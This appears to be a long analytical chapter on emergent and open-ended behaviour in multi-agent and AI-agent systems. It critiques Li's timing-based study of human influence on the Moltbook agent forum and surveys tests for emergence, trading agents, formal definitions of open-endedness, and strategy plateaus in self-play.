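In Emergence World, the researchers wrote the agents' instructions and published them, while on Moltbook thousands of strangers instructed the agents in private.

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents can write posts, comment and vote. This list of actions is even shorter than the one in Emergence World, but posts and comments take free text. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, declared humanity obsolete, and founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with lobster imagery of claws and moulting. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

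The forum had very little security. Researchers at the company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran its supposed 1.5 million agents, or about 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that people could post directly under any agent's name. A striking post might therefore have come from an agent acting alone, an agent whose owner had told it to write the post, or a person.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate these cases by timing. Most agents on Moltbook run on a program called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more. Each time, the agent looks at the forum, decides whether to post, and goes dormant again. A person, however, can tell an agent to post at any time. Li therefore reasoned that agents acting alone would post at regular intervals and that human requests would make the timing less regular.

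His measure is the *coefficient of variation* of the gaps between an agent's posts:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}.$$

Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4 hours but give a coefficient of 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

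He collected 226,938 posts from the first two weeks. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he classified 15.3 per cent as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as in between. The other 82 per cent of all agents had posted too rarely to classify.

### What irregular timing shows

OpenClaw agents decide at each visit whether to post, so their posting can be irregular without human influence. If an agent posts at random with probability $p$ on each visit, its coefficient is $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts on half of its visits scores 0.71, which is in the ambiguous group. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of them. A single server failure can also make an otherwise regular agent look human-influenced, since an agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours scores above 1.4.

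The results also depend on the period studied. In three-day windows, Li found that 9.2 per cent of active agents were autonomous just before the forum's shutdown and 47.9 per cent just after it. Extending the study from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share among the original agents, because some no longer looked regular.

Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. Li found that four accounts produced about a third of all the comments he collected, often within seconds of one another on the same post, and concluded that a person was running them with a script. The agents he classed as autonomous typically made 11.3 posts a day, about one every two hours, although Moltbook instructs agents to wait at least four hours between visits. Some of their owners may have set a timer to publish particular content.

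Li's main check uses an outage. After the security failure became known, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and owners had to log their agents in again when it came back. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were influencing the irregular agents.

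It is reasonable evidence that the owners of irregular agents were paying closer attention. But an attentive owner may still let the agent write its own posts. Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. He says in one place that human-operated agents returned first, but in another he attributes the high autonomous share in the days after the restart to agents on a timer resuming before their owners did. The second explanation conflicts with a restart that required owners to log in. The start and end times he lists for the shutdown are almost 68 hours apart, but they would be 44 hours apart if it began a day later, on the date he mentions elsewhere.

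Li had planned two further checks. If irregular timing reflects human involvement, agents with irregular timing should also write more promotional posts or have owners with different kinds of Twitter accounts. Both signals were statistically unrelated to timing. Li interprets this to mean that they capture separate aspects of human influence, which could be right, since an owner can easily schedule advertising at regular intervals. But he had introduced them as signals that should agree with the timing if his method worked. He acknowledges that he had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so its error rate is unknown.

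### Where the famous episodes came from

Li then looked for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines, and compared how common each was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post about it | Fall in its share of content after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Promoting cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
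| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Stories about "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li attributes the first four to people. He attributes the fifth to the platform, because Moltbook's instructions to every agent suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". He leaves the sixth undecided.

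The main finding is weaker than it sounds, because only four of the first posters could be classified. Only 15.3 per cent of all classified agents were autonomous, so four picked at random would have a $0.847^4$, or about 51 per cent, chance of including no autonomous agent. The falls after the restart are suggestive, but interest in a joke religion might have faded within a week anyway. Many early agents also never came back, including three-quarters of those that Li had first classed as autonomous.

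Li also uses the style of the posts as evidence. He argues that the first post on consciousness, which discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, was sophisticated enough to suggest careful human writing. The announcement of Crustafarianism, which offered 63 remaining seats for prophets, struck him as human humour. But language models learn from human writing and can easily produce both kinds of text, so style can't show whether a human prompted a post or a model was imitating human writing.

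Whether an owner or an agent started the religion may not matter much for the question of novelty. An owner who asked for one would have supplied the idea, and an agent that produced one unprompted had already been trained on text about many religions, including parodies. Li's study gives reason to doubt that the famous episodes emerged from agents talking to one another, but it doesn't establish who started them.

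### Human-like patterns without human-like conversation

Some statistics from Moltbook resemble those of human social networks. The agents formed more than 2,200 communities within days, and a few posts received nearly all the attention. An analysis by Tunguz, which Li cites, put the Gini coefficient of the votes at 0.979. This coefficient measures inequality from 0, where every post gets the same number of votes, to almost 1, where a single post gets them all. Votes on Moltbook were more unequal than attention on Twitter or YouTube.

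If a forum displays popular posts more prominently, those posts collect more votes even from readers who pick at random from what they see. Unequal attention can therefore arise without the agents having organised themselves into a society like ours.

The conversations looked much less human. If one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on one of the first agent's posts only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. Almost 94 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. In 86 per cent of cases, two agents first came into contact when one commented on a new post with few votes. In another analysis that Li cites, Lin and colleagues found that about a third of all messages were copies of viral templates.

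These figures matter for open-endedness because agents can only adapt to one another if they respond to one another. The hiders in hide-and-seek had to respond to the seekers' use of ramps, but an agent on Moltbook could post a manifesto, receive a few comments and never read them. Thousands of agents sharing a forum like this don't create an autocurriculum, because nothing one agent does becomes a problem for another to solve.

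## How to tell a new strategy from one the designers foresaw

Li's study of Moltbook tried to tell from the timing of posts whether agents or their owners were responsible for them. Even when a behaviour clearly comes from the agents, as in hide-and-seek, someone still has to show that the designers didn't foresee it.

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test for such claims in 1999. They thought that researchers in artificial life were too quick to call a surprising behaviour "emergent" and move on without looking for its cause. A behaviour passes their test if it meets three conditions:

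1. The designer built the system by specifying simple, local interactions.
2. An observer who knows the design describes what the whole system does over time, in different terms from the designer's.
3. The connection between the two descriptions isn't obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One of their examples is Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white cells. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black one, and switches the colour of each cell it lands on. No road is specified in these rules, but the ant eventually starts laying a repeating strip, or "highway", that extends indefinitely in one direction. The table gives their verdicts on this and three other systems.

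| System | What the designers specified | What the observer saw | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | How to react to each nearby arrangement of bricks | Elaborate nests like those of real wasps | Yes |
| Langton's ant | When to paint and which way to turn | An endless highway | Yes |
| Simulated birds | Avoid crowding, match neighbours' direction, stay close | A flock that parts around an obstacle and rejoins | Yes in 1987, arguably not since |
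| Mobile robot | Avoid obstacles and seek walls | The robot follows walls | No |

One test counts a behaviour as emergent only if it surprises people who know the agent's rules. A wall-following robot fails because anyone who knows that it seeks walls and avoids hitting things can work out that it will travel alongside them. Simulated flocking birds once passed, but they lost that status without any change to their rules, because by 1999 people in computer graphics used the technique so widely that it no longer surprised anyone.

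### Whose surprise counts

The birds illustrate the usual objection to the test, that surprise depends on the observer and wears off. *On Complexity and Emergence* points out that a property stops being surprising once the observer has recognised it, and offers a definition that doesn't require continued surprise. *The Machine as Data* (2015) proposes looking at the kind of language needed to define the outcome, rather than appealing to subjective judgement. *Detection and emergence* (2011), by contrast, treats emergence as entirely dependent on the observer.

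This dispute is serious for a theory of emergence, but it matters less here, because calling a behaviour unforeseen is already a claim about particular people at a particular time. If Baker and colleagues didn't predict box surfing before their agents did it, that remains true however obvious it looks today. Anyone making such a claim needs to specify who didn't foresee the behaviour and when.

Ronald and colleagues wanted the surprise to last. They argued that people are easily surprised, so the test should depend on how hard the observer has to work to connect the behaviour with the design. This makes the test less useful for identifying unforeseen strategies, because failing to explain a behaviour is different from failing to predict it.

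*Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) describes an engineer who uses simulated evolution to produce a robot that clears rubbish from offices at night. The robot picks up 72 per cent of the rubbish, but the engineer cannot explain its success in terms of sensors and motors. The example is not intended as a criticism of the test, but robots of this kind pass it even though clearing rubbish is exactly what the customer ordered. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise". Box surfing is the opposite case, since it was unforeseen but is easy to explain afterwards.

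*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) ties emergence so closely to surprise that it calls predicting emergence contradictory, since the only way to find out what will happen is to run the system. This claim is too strong for strategies. Baker and colleagues predicted that hiders would build forts, even though the hiders still had to discover how to build them.

### How often designers are surprised

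In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts of simulated evolution that surprised the people running it. They define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what someone expected from intuition, experience or theory. They asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which cover the work of more than 50 researchers.

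According to one of these, Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. In another experiment, simulated organisms could evolve their own mutation rates, which most researchers thought would help them adapt. Instead, the organisms evolved to stop mutating. This was an advantage in the short run because most mutations are harmful, but it ended further adaptation.

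Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in this field. Their collection can't show how common, because people don't submit stories about experiments that went as expected. The 90 submissions would mean that designers are almost always surprised if they came from 100 experiments, but almost never if they came from 100,000. Lehman and colleagues also say that they selected the best stories, and they suggest a survey of practitioners as future work.

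Researchers also tend to report only the final, successful experiment. When a simulated creature exploits a bug, they fix the bug and start again, and many consider their own surprise too subjective for a scientific paper. The published literature therefore probably contains too few surprises, whereas a collection of anecdotes consists almost entirely of them.

Hindsight is also a problem, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Lehman and colleagues therefore ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway, and believe experimenters can report their own surprise reliably. But an experimenter's memory of what they expected may also change once they know the result, and a story about a program surprising its designer is better if the designer was confident beforehand.

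### Forecasts made before the run

Designers can tell a new strategy from one they foresaw by writing down what they expect before they see the results. Ronald and colleagues suggested this in 1999 as a possible extension of the design condition in their test. Baker and colleagues, however, described what they had expected from hide-and-seek only after seeing the results.

*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) reports a more recent surprise with the same weakness. Auber gave language-model agents a shared canvas and no goal. Each agent controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels, could see the whole canvas, and had to do something together with the others. When people do the same activity, they usually produce noise at first, and then shared shapes gradually appear. Auber "expected, or hoped for" something similar. Instead, each agent drew an elaborate picture of its own,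 and the canvas became a collage.

Auber's explanation is that people simplify what they see because they can't take in the whole canvas, while a language model can describe it in as much detail as its owner will pay for. He adds that this isn't surprising in retrospect. His account is honest, and he calls the experiment preliminary, but without a prediction written down before the first session, readers can't tell whether he expected the shapes or only hoped for them.

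A useful forecast would list the strategies the designers think are likely, with a probability for each and a number of games by which it should appear. It should also give the probability that an unlisted strategy will appear. This last probability is easy to misuse, because anyone who has read a few of the stories above can predict that agents will exploit some flaw in a simulator, and will often be right, without having foreseen box surfing. Each forecast has to be specific enough that a stranger could watch a recording and decide whether it came true.

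It would also help to ask people outside the project to predict which strategies will appear. If only the designers make predictions, they may miss a strategy just because they lack imagination or have never played a similar game. A strategy that a dozen experienced players also failed to predict is much more likely to be new.

### One listed action or several

If agents can produce a behaviour by choosing a single action from their list, the designers must have thought of it, as with the arson tool in Emergence World. A behaviour that combines several actions could be the agents' own invention. Trade can be either kind, because designers can list it as an action or leave agents to assemble it from other actions.

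Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) made trade one of the available actions in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents produce, eat and trade apples and bananas in a simulated world called Fruit Market. Apple farmers produce more apples at a time but can get a larger reward for eating bananas, and the reverse holds for banana farmers. According to *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent broadcasts one of nineteen offers written by the designers, and if another agent accepts, the software carries out the swap. Eighteen of the offers cover every exchange of one to three apples for one to three bananas, in either direction ($3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$).

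Swapping fruit was therefore the designers' idea, although the agents still had to learn that it benefited them. The agents also haggled, which was not on the list. They would broadcast the offer that suited them best, then ask for less in return when they met others with counter-offers, until two of them agreed.

When the researchers changed supply or demand, prices mostly moved in the direction economics predicts. Introductory textbooks had described these effects long before the run, so the price movements were foreseen.

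On some maps, apples were plentiful on one side and bananas on the other, and prices came to differ between regions. Some agents became merchants, buying apples where they were cheap and carrying them across the map to sell for more. This strategy was unprogrammed, since it combined trading with travel and no single action corresponded to it. But it is hard to call it unforeseen, because the designers were looking for basic economic phenomena and merchants have traded this way since ancient times.

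Suppose instead that agents had no trade offers and could only move in four directions, pick up an item or put one down. In the simplest swap, each agent would put down its own fruit, take two steps to the other's and pick it up, four actions in all. If both agents chose at random from the six actions, they would get all eight choices right about once in $6^8$, or 1.7 million, attempts. With trade offers, two agents choosing at random from nineteen would make a particular matching pair about once in $19^2 = 361$ attempts. Johanson and colleagues point out more generally that the chance of finding a sequence of actions at random falls exponentially with its length.

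Nothing would enforce the deal, either. An agent that puts its apple down first may lose it to a partner that keeps the banana. A gift, a trade and a theft would all consist of the same two actions, picking up and putting down, and would differ only in who did which and when. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the learning agents developed both exchange and "tolerated theft", anthropologists' term for letting others take food that isn't worth defending.

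Agents that learned to swap fruit by combining picking up and putting down would have invented much more than agents that accepted an offer from a menu, even if both exchanged the same fruit. Johanson and colleagues also tried other trading actions, including dropping and giving items, and report that the choice of actions could make trade more or less likely to emerge.

Counting the steps in a strategy can be misleading when judging whether the designers foresaw it. AlphaGo's move 37 was a single action from a fixed list, placing a stone, and it was unusual because of where the stone went. The hiders' shelters in the hide-and-seek experiment took many coordinated steps, but the designers had expected them.

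### The record of known strategies

To show that a strategy has not been recorded before, researchers have to search earlier work, and they may not know the field well enough to recognise a new result. Lehman and colleagues describe how Carole Knibbe, then a PhD student, thought her simulation of evolving genomes had produced only a trivial result. Genomes were smaller when mutation rates were higher, including their non-coding parts. She happened to mention this to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret, who told her that the result for the non-coding parts, which no model had predicted, was "a scoop". Researchers who don't know the field well can also mistake an old strategy for a new one, so specialists from outside the project can help catch both mistakes.

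In very small games, designers can list every possible policy. A prisoner's dilemma player who remembers one round has only 16 deterministic policies, so no deterministic player with that memory can produce a policy that is missing from the list. People can still discover something new about what a policy does, as Press and Dyson did with extortionate strategies.

Showing that a language model's strategy is new requires checking all the text the model was trained on. Outsiders usually can't search that text, so they may be able to show that a strategy is old but can rarely show that it is new.

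### Changing or removing the opponents

A behaviour may be unprogrammed and unforeseen even if it doesn't depend on the other agents. To check whether it does, researchers can run the same agents alone, against opponents that act at random, or against opponents that have stopped learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made a similar comparison in their test with randomly filled price tables.

Auber's later experiments show why such a comparison is needed. When his agents could give only limited descriptions of the canvas, they began to converge on shared forms, and some attracted more attention than others. In the last phase, agents also tried to predict how the canvas would change, and all could see a ranking of their accuracy. A clear hierarchy formed, with the best predictors at the top. Auber suggests that such inequality is irreducible in systems of interacting predictors, even when the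 rules treat them all alike.

However, a public ranking already provides most of a hierarchy. One could test the explanation by showing some groups of agents a ranking in random order. If they still followed whichever agent was at the top, the hierarchy would be due more to the display than to any agent's skill at prediction. Auber's stronger evidence is the unequal attention he saw before introducing the ranking, but he describes it only as an early sign.

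If hiders never build shelters without seekers, that shows that opponents give them a reason to build, but not that the opponents must keep adapting. Testing agents against opponents that have stopped learning helps to separate these two effects. Axelrod's evolving players faced eight programs that never changed and still found an unforeseen way to exploit one of them, so their discovery required opponents but not an autocurriculum.

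### Repeating the run

If a striking behaviour normally occurs in one run in twenty, it has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the only run that researchers report. It would have to occur in about 74 per cent of runs to have the same chance of appearing in ten runs out of ten, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. Researchers can therefore learn much more about what the system tends to do from ten such runs than from one, although rare behaviour can be just as new as common behaviour.

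Repeating an experiment can also help reveal the cause of a result. In one experiment Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated organisms could produce a substance that helped everyone nearby but put the producer at a disadvantage. Researchers let this cooperation evolve while the disadvantage was small, then increased it. Most populations quickly lost the genes for cooperation, but some kept them even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

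A master's student named Frénoy looked at the genomes and found that the surviving genes often overlapped with genes essential to the organism's metabolism, so a mutation could hardly remove a surviving gene without destroying an essential one. He had never heard of overlapping genes and assumed they were a quirk of the software until colleagues told him that they exist in nature.

Averages over many runs can hide unexpected behaviour. The reviewers of a paper on Avida noticed that its populations fell into two distinct groups. The programs in one group turned out to be about twice as long as the original, so an average length for all the populations would have described neither group. Avida programs copy themselves one instruction at a time in a loop. A mutation had added a second copying instruction to the loop, so the program checked whether it had finished only after every two instructions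 it copied. A program of 51 instructions would then check after copying 50 and 52 instructions, miss the end at 51, and carry on until it had copied itself twice.

### Counting new types that last

A long evolutionary run can produce more strategies than anyone could inspect, so researchers count them automatically. A plain count of new types is not much use, because mutation keeps producing them and most are worse than their parents. Metrics from artificial life therefore also measure what happens to a type after it appears. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* mentions a filter by Dolson and colleagues, which measures how many generations an organism has persisted, and the "evolutionary activity" statistics of Bedau and colleagues.

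Types can also last by luck. In a population that always has 1,000 members, all equally likely to reproduce, each new mutant has a 1 in 1,000 chance that its descendants will eventually take over, even though it has no advantage. If 100 mutants are born in every generation, one whose descendants will take over appears about once every ten generations.

A *neutral control* corrects for types that last by luck. It is a second simulation with the same population size and mutation rate, but successful types have no advantage, so any that last do so by chance. Only the excess over that number in the original simulation is evidence of adaptation. Shannon switched off adaptation in Lindgren's model for the same reason.

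These statistics depend on what counts as a type. If researchers compare code, as they could with the warriors in Digital Red Queen, they may count the same strategy many times. The statistics also cannot show that a strategy was unforeseen or absent from the historical record.

### A formal definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* measures surprise by the size of an observer's prediction errors rather than by how surprised the observer feels. A system produces a series of outputs, which might be moves, strategies or whole policies. An observer builds a statistical model from the first $t$ outputs and uses it to predict a later output, $T$. The prediction error is $\ell(t,T)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes its average over identical copies of the system.

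A system is *novel* if an observer that stops learning finds that harder outputs always lie ahead. In symbols, for every $t$ and every $T > t$ there is some later $T'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the past always makes a given output easier to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T.$$

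An open-ended system is both novel and learnable. Physics is novel to a student who knows only Newton's mechanics, because Maxwell's equations would be hard for the student to predict, quantum mechanics harder and modern particle physics harder still. It is also learnable, because studying each theory makes the next one less surprising.

For an agent with two actions, C and D, we can treat each move as one output. If we write C as 1 and D as 0, the observer can predict a number between 0 and 1, and the error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the move.

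If the agent alternates between C and D, an observer that looks for repeating patterns will soon predict every later move exactly. The observer's error is then zero however far ahead it predicts, so later moves are no harder to predict than earlier ones and the agent isn't novel. Strictly speaking, the agent isn't learnable either, because the error can't fall any further.

If the agent flips a fair coin for every move, the observer can do no better than predict 1/2. It doesn't know this at the start, so suppose it predicts the share of C moves it has seen so far. Its expected error is

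$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{4t}.$$

The 1/4 comes from the coin and is constant. The other term comes from the observer's imperfect estimate of the coin, and it shrinks as $t$ grows. The error falls from 0.5 after one flip to 0.275 after ten and 0.2525 after a hundred, so the coin flipper is learnable. But $T$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so an observer that stops learning after ten flips has the same expected error, 0.275, on the eleventh flip and on the millionth. Because later flips are no harder to predict, the agent isn't novel.

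A measure of novelty that only checked for repeats would wrongly give random coin flips a high score. A thousand flips have $2^{1000}$ possible records, so almost every record is one that nobody has seen before.

An agent could also be novel without being learnable. Suppose it adopts a new and unrelated rule every thousand moves. Each new rule may baffle the observer, but knowing the old rules doesn't help to predict the next one.

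The alternating agent and the coin flipper both fail to be open-ended, but not because they have only two actions. The result depends on what counts as an output. Lindgren's players also had two actions, but if the outputs are whole policies, an observer who knew only the earliest, shortest ones would have had more trouble predicting the longer ones that came later. His population still fails in the long run because it stabilised.

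### What the definition leaves out

Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* counts AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, who found its successive policies novel and could learn from them. Someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in them. An average player would eventually stop learning, because the program's style would become too strange to imitate. The observer's measure of error also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the outputs, make up a more interesting series and credit the system with it.

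The definition is also hard to apply in practice. No finite run can confirm or refute novelty, because an output that is harder to predict may always come later, as box surfing did after a long lull. The definition therefore has a version with a time limit. Under that version, an agent called AdA, which trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, counts as open-ended for about a month, after which its new abilities begin to level off. Even this version has to be read loosely, because the last output before the limit has no later one to compare it with.

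The learnability condition is also very strict, because one additional observation that makes a prediction slightly worse violates it. A weaker variant allows this with some small probability.

The definition of open-endedness requires outputs to be novel and learnable but not effective, so a series of losing strategies could meet it. Lehman and colleagues use a standard definition of creativity that requires an invention to be effective as well as original. An open-ended system also may not have explored every part of its problem, as the encirclement that KataGo missed shows.

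Applying the definition requires choosing a way to measure predictability. People can rate the outputs, a language model can judge them, or researchers can train a predictive model on the outputs and track its errors. Human ratings are slow, and raters forget. For example, someone reading through Wikipedia who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, and may wrongly conclude that the material is no longer learnable.

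Language models are much faster judges but need checking, as Akkil and colleagues found when they used one to look for deception. A trained predictor gives exact numbers, but they depend on what it is able to learn. For example, after any even number of moves, the observer that only counted how often the coin flipper played C would also predict 1/2 for the alternating agent, so it could not distinguish the two agents.

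## What kept new strategies coming and what ended them

In all six cases, agents did things that nobody had programmed, whether they had two actions or more than a hundred. The table compares what they had to work with and how far they got. Each grade is the highest the evidence supports for any system in that case.

| Case | Actions | Memory | Can agents change a lasting shared world? | Do opponents adapt? | Highest grade of novelty | Plateau? |
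|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Usually one to three rounds | No | Yes, in Lindgren's simulation | Unforeseen, perhaps new to the record | Yes |
| Programs in computer memory | 32 instructions in Tierra, about $10^{11}$ in Core War | Their own code and data | Yes, throughout a run | Yes | Unforeseen | Yes in Tierra; change slowed in Core War |
| Hide-and-seek | 3 kinds | Within one game | Yes, for one game | Yes | Unforeseen | Probably, after six stages |
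| Go | At most 362 moves | Hardly needed, because the board is visible | Yes, for one game | Yes, in self-play | Probably new to the record | Partly: most later attacks on KataGo varied one idea |
| Pricing | 15 prices | One round | No | Until they stop learning | Unprogrammed, perhaps unforeseen | Yes |
| Language-model towns | Over 120 tools, some taking free text | Diaries and summaries | Yes, for 15 days | They respond to what they read, but the models stay the same | Unprogrammed, perhaps unforeseen | Apparently, within a week |

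More actions didn't lead to more novelty. Axelrod's evolving players had two moves and found a strategy he hadn't thought possible, while the agents in Emergence World had over 120 tools and mostly did what their instructions suggested. This comparison is rough because the cases differ in almost everything else. New strategies are also easier to recognise in Go than in hide-and-seek, because experts can compare Go moves with centuries of recorded games, and hide-and-seek has no similar record.

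A world where changes persist can substitute for memory. A hider doesn't have to remember locking a ramp, because the ramp stays locked. A defection in the prisoner's dilemma leaves no such trace, so it can affect later play only if someone remembers it. Comparing Go programs, which hardly need memory, with the language-model agents, which had the most, therefore makes memory look less important than it is. Memory and persistent changes both increase the number of situations an agent can respond to differently, which is the exponent $H$ in the count of policies, $A^H$.

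The effect is clearer in comparisons within a single case. Pricing algorithms without memory charged almost competitive prices. Tierra's parasites needed to run code that other creatures had left in shared memory, so they could not exist in Avida, where memory was private.

Every case in the table includes some adaptation, so the table can't show what happens without it. Axelrod's players showed that a first surprise doesn't require adapting opponents, but a series of surprises seems to. Once an agent has found the best reply to a fixed opponent, it can't do any better against that opponent. When Shannon switched off adaptation in Lindgren's model, the sudden upheavals disappeared.

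Adapting opponents therefore seem to matter most for keeping new strategies coming, but most of the plateaus occurred despite them. Some plateaus came when agents had no useful reply left, as when the hiders lock everything in time and the seekers can do nothing. Others came because agents had stopped looking for better strategies. Most of the pricing algorithms could still have earned more with a different policy, and KataGo's self-play had missed a strategy that an amateur can carry out. More exploration or a different opponent can end this second kind of plateau, but when agents have no useful reply, somebody has to change the world or the rules.

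### Changing the list of actions

The best way to find out how much the action set matters would be to change only the action set. Few of the experiments on these six cases did that, and none of those few measured how long new strategies kept appearing.

Adding actions can make it harder to learn a strategy that was already possible with fewer. The clearest examples come from pricing experiments. Calvano and colleagues found that sellers colluded less when they had more prices to choose from, as did Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. The added prices only divided the same range more finely, so these experiments don't show what adding a new kind of action would do.

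Removing an action can have little effect. When Cicala and colleagues removed the instruction that copies a block of memory, programs evolved a slower substitute.

More generally, agents can often build a large set of actions out of a small one. With two actions, $k$ steps can spell out $2^k$ messages, so choosing one of $A$ options takes at most $\lceil \log_2 A \rceil$ steps. Seven steps are enough to pick one of 120 tools, nine to pick a point on a Go board, and 37 to pick one of Core War's $10^{11}$ instructions. Tierra's creatures similarly built numbers out of single binary digits.

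Combining several actions to express one choice works only if the environment stays unchanged until the agent finishes. In the prisoner's dilemma, every move immediately affects the score, so a player who used four moves as a code would be scored on all four. The finished sequence must also have an effect in the environment. In hide-and-seek, no combination of moving and grabbing could have replaced the hiders' lock action, and without it the seekers could have dragged the shelter apart. The choice of available actions can therefore matter a great deal even when their number doesn't.

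It would be useful to run hide-and-seek several times with the same training, adding or removing one action each time, and count the stages of strategy that emerge. Until someone does this, the claim that the number of actions matters less than memory, a changeable world and adapting opponents rests mainly on comparisons between very different systems.

### Repeating states

In a *deterministic* system, the present state determines the next one. If the system has $N$ possible states, any $N+1$ consecutive steps must include some state twice. The same states then follow it as before, so the system repeats forever. The state includes everything that affects the future, such as the agents' memories, what they have learned, and the simulation's random number generator.

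This limit matters in practice for small systems. Once Calvano and colleagues' two sellers stop learning and experimenting, their next prices depend only on the last price each one charged. There are 225 possible pairs of prices, so the sellers must start repeating themselves within 225 rounds.

In larger systems, the limit has no practical effect. Tierra's soup holds 60,000 instructions, and each of the 32 kinds of instruction takes five bits to store, so the soup alone has $2^{300{,}000}$ states, or about $10^{90{,}000}$. A computer that had carried out a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than $10^{36}$. A system can start repeating long before it has visited every state, but one this large doesn't have to repeat within any time that people could wait.

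True randomness would prevent exact repetition, although the system would still have a finite number of states. If memory can grow without limit, so can the number of states. Lindgren's players could lengthen their memories, but their population still reached a plateau. A shortage of states can't explain the plateaus researchers have seen, because they came far too early.

### Going round in circles

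A system can also keep changing without improving. To test how easily this happens, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 programs of different strengths to play each of several games. They started with a small population of the weakest programs. At every step, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that could beat the current population on average.

Small populations cycled through strategies without getting stronger. Larger ones got stronger but became stuck in cycles below the top level. Populations above a critical size, which depended on the game, reached the best strategies in almost every real game tested. In a population that large, a new member had to beat so many different styles that it couldn't succeed by exploiting just one.

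This doesn't work for every game. In the Disc game, an artificial game similar to rock-paper-scissors, the population kept cycling no matter how large it was. At the other extreme, when players differ only in strength, so that the stronger one always has the advantage, training against a single opponent is enough.

Keeping a variety of old opponents, as many self-play systems do, therefore prevents one kind of stagnation. But it does so by helping the population reach the strongest strategies, after which there are no stronger ones left to find.

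### Fewer styles at the top

Czarnecki and colleagues compare the games people enjoy to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of styles at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, and widest at a fairly low level of skill. It narrows again towards the strongest play, where having the right style for a particular opponent is no longer enough to win.

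The researchers measured the width by sorting strategies into layers. They found a mixture of strategies that no other strategy could beat on average, and made the strategies in it the top layer. They then repeated this with the remaining strategies until none were left. In games including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, the largest layers were in the middle.

If this holds generally, effective self-play will reduce the variety of strategies as it improves. The drift of Core War champions towards similar behaviour fits this pattern, although the Core War evidence was weak.

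Czarnecki and colleagues proved only that these games contain very long cycles. Their evidence for the narrowing comes from samples, mostly of programs that search through possible moves, and a different sample might contain styles that these programs never use. Their analysis also covers only games where one player's gain is the other's loss, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma and pricing.

In some games, the range of strategies doesn't narrow as players improve. In Blotto, players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and a player who always favours the same one is easy to beat. A strong player therefore has to mix unpredictably among many arrangements, and the range of strategies keeps widening at higher skill levels. But there is little to learn from this variety, because many of the arrangements are the same idea with the battlefields swapped.

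KataGo beats human amateurs, the amateurs beat KataGo's adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle also makes it harder to tell when a system has reached the highest level of play. A system may appear to have run out of new styles only because all its opponents share the same blind spot.

### POET: inventing the obstacle course

If agents run out of useful replies in a fixed world, one solution is to keep changing the world. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that adapting opponents aren't enough, because players who compete only at Go will never learn to write poetry. Their system generates new tasks while it trains agents to solve them.

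Each agent is a two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world. At every step, it sets four motors, one for each hip and knee. This action space never changes. The system begins with a single walker on level ground and repeats three steps:

1. It makes new obstacle courses by randomly altering old ones whose walkers are doing well. It keeps those that are neither too hard nor too easy and gives priority to the ones least like earlier courses.
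2. It trains each walker on its own course.
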